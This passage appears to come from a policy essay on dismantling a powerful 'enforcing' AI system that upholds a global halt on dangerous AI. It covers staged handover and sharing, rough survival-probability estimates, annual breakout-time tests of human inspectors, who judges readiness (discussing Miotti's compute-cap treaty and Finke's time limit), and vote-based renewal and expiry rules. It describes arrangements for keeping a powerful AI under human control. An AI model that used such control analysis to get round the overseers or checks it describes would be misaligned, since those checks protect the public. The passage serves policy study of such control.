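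Real violators may also hide better than the test team does, so the parties should let the team use new methods. They should repeat the test every year, including after the weights are deleted, because breakout time may keep shrinking. If inspectors fail a test after the deletion, the parties will have to improve monitoring, cut the number of chips or consider rebuilding the system.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the stages help. Suppose one recipient holds the narrowed system for three years, with a and r both at 1 per cent. Five holders then share it for five years at the table's rates, including the 5 per cent risk of the handover. After that, inspectors are ready and keep r to 1 per cent for the remaining 12 years. The chances of getting through the three periods are 94, 88 and 89 per cent, or 73 per cent overall.

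Dismantling the system on the first day, with eight years of weak monitoring while the inspectors learned, would have given 64 per cent. If the inspectors had been ready that day, it would have given 82 per cent. The stages are useful only while people are still learning to replace the system.

With these numbers, the parties would do slightly better, at 75 per cent, if they skipped sharing and let the first recipient keep the narrowed system for all eight years. Narrowing has already removed much of the danger, so sharing takes about ten years to make up for its risky start. In this plan, sharing mainly protects against a sole owner who refuses to take the last step, and it becomes worthwhile if the chance of that refusal is more than about 22 per cent.

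### Who decides that people are ready?

Whoever judges the tests could postpone dismantling the system forever. A director who wants to keep it can always find another danger to study or another test to add, and may honestly believe this is necessary. The Baruch Plan of 1946 had the same weakness.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, leaves much of this decision to a single agency. Under his draft treaty, governments would limit the computing power that developers may use and negotiate to create an agency that enforces the limits. The same agency would research powerful AI, and could lift the moratorium if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could build and use human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Governments would meet every year to review the limits, but the draft doesn't define compelling evidence. If the agency also owned an enforcing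 system, it would be judging whether the world still needed the most powerful thing it owned.

The parties could put the tests in the handover agreement and have them judged by people who neither run the system nor work for its owner. They would still have to keep anyone from manipulating the estimates and test conditions. Suppose inspectors must stop a test cluster within half the estimated breakout time, and they take 30 days. They pass if the estimate is 90 days but fail if it is 50, so a director who controls the estimate can make them fail without changing the test itself. The test team could also make its clusters unrealistically hard to find. Several groups should estimate breakout time separately, and the parties should agree in advance on the test team's budget and the size of its clusters.

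Finke recommends a time limit for the halt as a whole. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The time limit stops the organisation from prolonging the halt on its own authority, but Finke warns that companies might use the time before it expires to prepare for a burst of development.

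An enforcing system's authority could have a separate deadline from the halt. It might expire after five years, while human inspectors continued to enforce the ban on dangerous AI. The owner would have to persuade other governments to renew the system, and each renewal could require more votes. If renewal took five of nine governments the first time, six the second and seven the third, any three could force the owner to give up the system by voting against the third renewal. They would need a way to enforce this, such as chip licences that only they could renew.

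Automatic expiry stops the owner from blocking a shutdown, but it lets anyone who wants the system gone block its renewal. Three governments that planned to build dangerous AI could vote together against renewal, even if the inspectors had failed every test. The parties have to decide which would be worse, a deadlock that keeps the system running or one that shuts it down. A deadlock should switch the system off if the yearly risk of keeping it, a + r, is higher than the yearly risk of relying on inspectors alone. Since the parties will be unsure of both figures, they could agree that a deadlock only seals the system, and that it can be deleted only after the inspectors have passed their tests.
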